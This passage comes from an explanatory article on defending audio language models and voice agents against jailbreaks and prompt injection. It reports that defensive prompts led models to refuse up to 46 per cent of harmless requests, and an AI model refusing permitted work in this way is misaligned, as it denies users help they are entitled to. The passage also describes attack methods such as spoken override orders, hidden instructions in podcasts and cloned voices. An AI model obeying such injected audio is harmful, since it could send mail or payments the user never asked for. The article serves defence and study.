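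The averaging may also help an attacker, who can surround a short instruction with harmless speech. A two-second instruction occupies only 100 of the 1,500 vectors, less than 7 per cent of the average. Ranjan and colleagues consider the averaging an advantage because they expect malicious intent to last through most of a recording.

The labels are another difficulty. In one example labeled malicious, a speaker claims to be the system administrator and asks for a password reset, which a real administrator might also do. A guard model can be trained to treat such claims as risky, but it can't determine from the recording whether they are true.

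AudioGuard, built by Kang and colleagues, examines the sound and the words separately. One part identifies sound events and features of the speaker's voice. The other transcribes the speech and classifies the text. A final step combines the results according to the application. For example, a voice-cloning service may need to reject a public figure's voice whatever is said, while a voice-chat service mostly needs to check what people say.

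Kang and colleagues report that AudioGuard is about 15 per cent more accurate than Gemini 3 used as a guard, with nearly half the delay. Their own benchmark favours this design because they kept unsafe clips only if a transcript-only filter had failed to flag them. The benchmark can therefore test what text filters miss, but not how often they miss it in everyday use. AudioGuard also did better on several other benchmarks, which makes the result more convincing.

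### Two defences on ten models

Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield and a defensive prompt, which is an added instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rates across the ten models and the share of 100 harmless requests that the systems refused.

| Method | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
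| Literal attack | 0.176 | 0.004 | 0.073 |
| Narrative framing | 0.376 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| Content dilution | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 |
| Signal variation, best of 20 | 0.223 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| Acoustic variation, best of 20 | 0.458 | 0.441 | 0.098 |
| Average of the six rows | 0.245 | 0.165 | 0.064 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.171 | 0.307 | 0.461 |

The averages include the plain request, which involves no attack. Without it, they would be 0.280, 0.190 and 0.077.

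VoiceShield almost eliminated the literal attack, in which the speaker orders the model to ignore its rules. Its training data contained many such orders. It did little to stop acoustic variation, perhaps partly because those clips covered ten languages and VoiceShield was trained only on English. The attacker also gets 20 attempts. A guard with an independent 50% chance of blocking each version would block all 20 in only about one request in a million.

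The false alarms are harder to reconcile with the developers' results. On three of the ten models, adding VoiceShield raised refusals of the 100 harmless requests by 17, so it must have blocked at least 17 of them. In its developers' test, it flagged one harmless request in 647. The harmless requests in the later test often touched on sensitive subjects (one involved a story whose main character uses heroin), so ordinary voicemails would probably cause fewer false alarms.

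The defensive prompt stopped more attacks overall but also caused more refusals. The models refused 46.1 per cent of the harmless requests on average, even though the prompt told them to answer harmless educational, historical and fictional requests. The effect varied widely between models. On MiDashengLM, refusals rose from 5 to 14 per cent while average attack success fell from 0.320 to 0.107. On Voxtral-Small, refusals rose from 1 to 51 per cent, and content dilution succeeded more often, at 0.50 instead of 0.39. An operator would have to test a defensive prompt on the exact model in use.

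These tests covered only jailbreaks, so they don't show how well either defence would work against a hidden instruction in a podcast or a polite request in a manager's cloned voice.

### Warnings and self-review

Chen and colleagues tried two prompt-based defences against AudioHijack on Voxtral-Mini. The first added a description of the attack and two examples to the prompt, then told the model to ignore injected instructions. One example showed the model answering a question normally, and the other showed it responding to a request for a transcript with an order to delete all emails.

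For most misbehaviours, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than 0.07. The drop was larger for phishing links and for attacks that make the model refuse ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues had prepared the clips for a model without the warning, so an attacker who designed clips with the warning in mind could probably do better. But the prompt may have been weak, because its second example contained only the hijacked reply and not the correct one.

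The second defence was self-review, in which the model was given the user's instruction and its own reply and had to decide whether the reply reflected an injected command. It caught 28 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless cases. It was better at spotting openly malicious replies, but nearly always missed attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim it couldn't hear, since ordinary replies can look the same.

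If one recording in 10,000 is an attack, self-review has a 28 per cent chance of catching it and produces about 400 false alarms for every 10,000 recordings. It also has to run before any tool does, or the system could act on the attack, for example by sending an email, before the review is finished.

A separate program could compare the user's request with the proposed action without processing the audio. If the employee asked only for a summary and the model tries to send an email, a simple rule is enough to block the email.

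### Why validation is often the wrong remedy

Poll makes a similar argument about SQL injection. Apostrophes have a special meaning in database queries, but rejecting them all would also reject valid names, such as the Dutch town 's-Hertogenbosch. Adding a backslash to neutralise the apostrophe on arrival isn't a good solution either, because the name may later appear on a web page or an address label, where the backslash would be wrong.

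Poll's preferred solution is a prepared statement. The program first sends the database a query with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose town is ___". The database works out the structure of the query before it receives the town, so the characters entered for the town can't change that structure.

The same reasoning applies to recordings. A podcast about fraud may quote a sentence such as "forward this email to our new address", and a filter that rejected every recording with such a sentence would make the podcast impossible to summarise. A closer equivalent to the prepared statement is to decide the agent's steps from the employee's request before any model processes the recording, so that the recording can supply details for those steps but can't add new ones.

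A language model can't guarantee this separation by itself, because it processes the user's request and the recording together. Telling it that the recording is only data may influence its reply, but doesn't guarantee that the model will treat it that way. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test, a model often sent replies that the user hadn't asked for. Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to enforce the separation.

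Poll acknowledges that prepared statements don't suit every task, for example when users design their own searches and so determine the structure of the query. An employee who tells the agent to "do whatever my manager asks in this voicemail" creates the same difficulty, because the recording determines the agent's steps.

### Marking recordings as data and tracking their contents

The employee's agent could use two models. The first receives only the employee's typed request and plans the steps. The second processes the recording but has no tools, and can return only a summary or specific details such as an invoice number. Ordinary software carries out the plan.

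The software also labels the recording as third-party data and copies that label to anything derived from it. Security engineers call this taint tracking. Before each action, the software checks the labels on the values that action would use.

| Value | Source | Use allowed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| "Process today's voicemail" | Employee | Choose the steps |
| Invoice number | Voicemail | Look up the invoice |
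| New bank account number | Voicemail | Show it to the employee |
| Supplier's existing account number | Company records | Prepare a draft payment |

Poll recommends using a programming language's types to track such differences. For instance, the payment function could accept only values of the type "approved account", which only the approval software can create. If a programmer mistakenly passes the function an account number taken straight from a voicemail, the program won't compile.

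The software also has to keep the labels when it stores data. Suppose the agent saves a summary of the podcast and reads it again a week later. If the software then treats the summary as the company's own note, an instruction copied from the podcast could gain authority it didn't have before. Poll warns about this kind of delayed injection, in which data from an apparently trusted source contains an attack.

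Tracking is usually combined with least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. If the model that summarises podcasts has no email tool, a hijacked model can still write a command to send an email, but no program will carry it out.

These limits make the agent less useful because it can't listen to a message and decide freely what to do next, which is much of the appeal of a voice agent. An operator can restore some of that freedom by offering a short list of permitted actions, such as proposing a meeting or drafting a payment, but unusual requests will still need a person. Labels can also spread too far. If the agent combines a voicemail with the employee's calendar and marks the whole result as third-party data, it may ask for approval of nearly everything.

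Tracking also doesn't make a recording's contents true. A hijacked summary can still misreport what the podcast host said or include a phishing link, and the employee may believe it.

### Confirmation before an action

AudioHijack's success rate against Voxtral-Mini was between 0.89 and 0.96 on attacks that needed only one tool. It was 0.59 on the two-step attack with the calendar and email tools, partly because the model tended to ask the user to confirm an email. Chen and colleagues describe this as modest resistance, which seems fair, since most of the attacks still worked. Whether the user was asked depended on the model's output, whereas software that holds every outgoing email until the user approves it would require confirmation every time.

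Chen and colleagues reported their attack to Microsoft and Mistral. Microsoft told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, in a statement quoted by the news site Futurism, that the study had tested models through direct interaction, but that in practice developers often build models into applications. Microsoft said it offers these developers tools and guidance for adding further protection. Mistral did not respond to the magazine.

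Microsoft's point is reasonable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested isolated models and a few simple voice agents, and a confirmation step belongs in the application. But this leaves protection to each developer, and in the quoted statement Microsoft doesn't name a safeguard that would have stopped the attack.

A confirmation screen should show the recipient, amount and account number from the actual command, because a hijacked model could write a misleading description of it. The user should confirm with a button or a password rather than a spoken "yes", which an attacker could include in the recording.

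People also stop reading confirmations that appear too often. Suppose the employee's agent takes 200 actions a day, of which 190 are searches, summaries and drafts that are easy to undo. If the agent asks only about the other ten, such as payments and emails to people outside the company, the employee has a realistic chance of checking each one.

For the riskiest actions, the employee's own confirmation may not be enough, because the employee may have believed the cloned voice too. The operator can require separate approval from someone authorised to spend the money, through a channel that the sender of the recording doesn't control. This could be an approval app on the manager's registered phone or a call to the number in the staff directory. Calling a number given in the voicemail would just reach the attacker.

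Operators can test these rules before using them. Poll suggests listing abuse cases, which are things an attacker might try, and turning them into test requests that the system should refuse. One test could be a clear voicemail in the manager's voice asking for payment to an unknown account.

### The recordings under these rules

Suppose the agent now uses separate models for planning and listening, and every payment to a new account needs approval in the manager's app.

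The hidden instruction in B may still hijack the model that processes the podcast. But that model has no access to email, and the employee asked only for a summary, so the employee's messages are not sent to anyone. The summary may still be useless or false.

For C, the agent prepares a draft payment and sends it to the manager's app. The manager sees the supplier, amount and account number for a payment they never requested, and declines it. This works however good the voice clone is, because the agent doesn't need to detect it. To get the payment through, the attacker would need to control the manager's phone or persuade the manager to approve it.

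The manager in D gets the same notification and approves the payment from the railway platform. This takes a few seconds, or much longer if the phone has no signal, in which case the company may miss the end-of-day deadline. A manager who speaks through a synthesiser can approve a payment the same way, without having to pass a voice test.

Approval in the app can't protect the company if the manager in D believed a forged invoice, because the manager would approve the payment to the fraudster's account. For a change of bank details, the company could also require someone in accounts to call the supplier on a number already on file.
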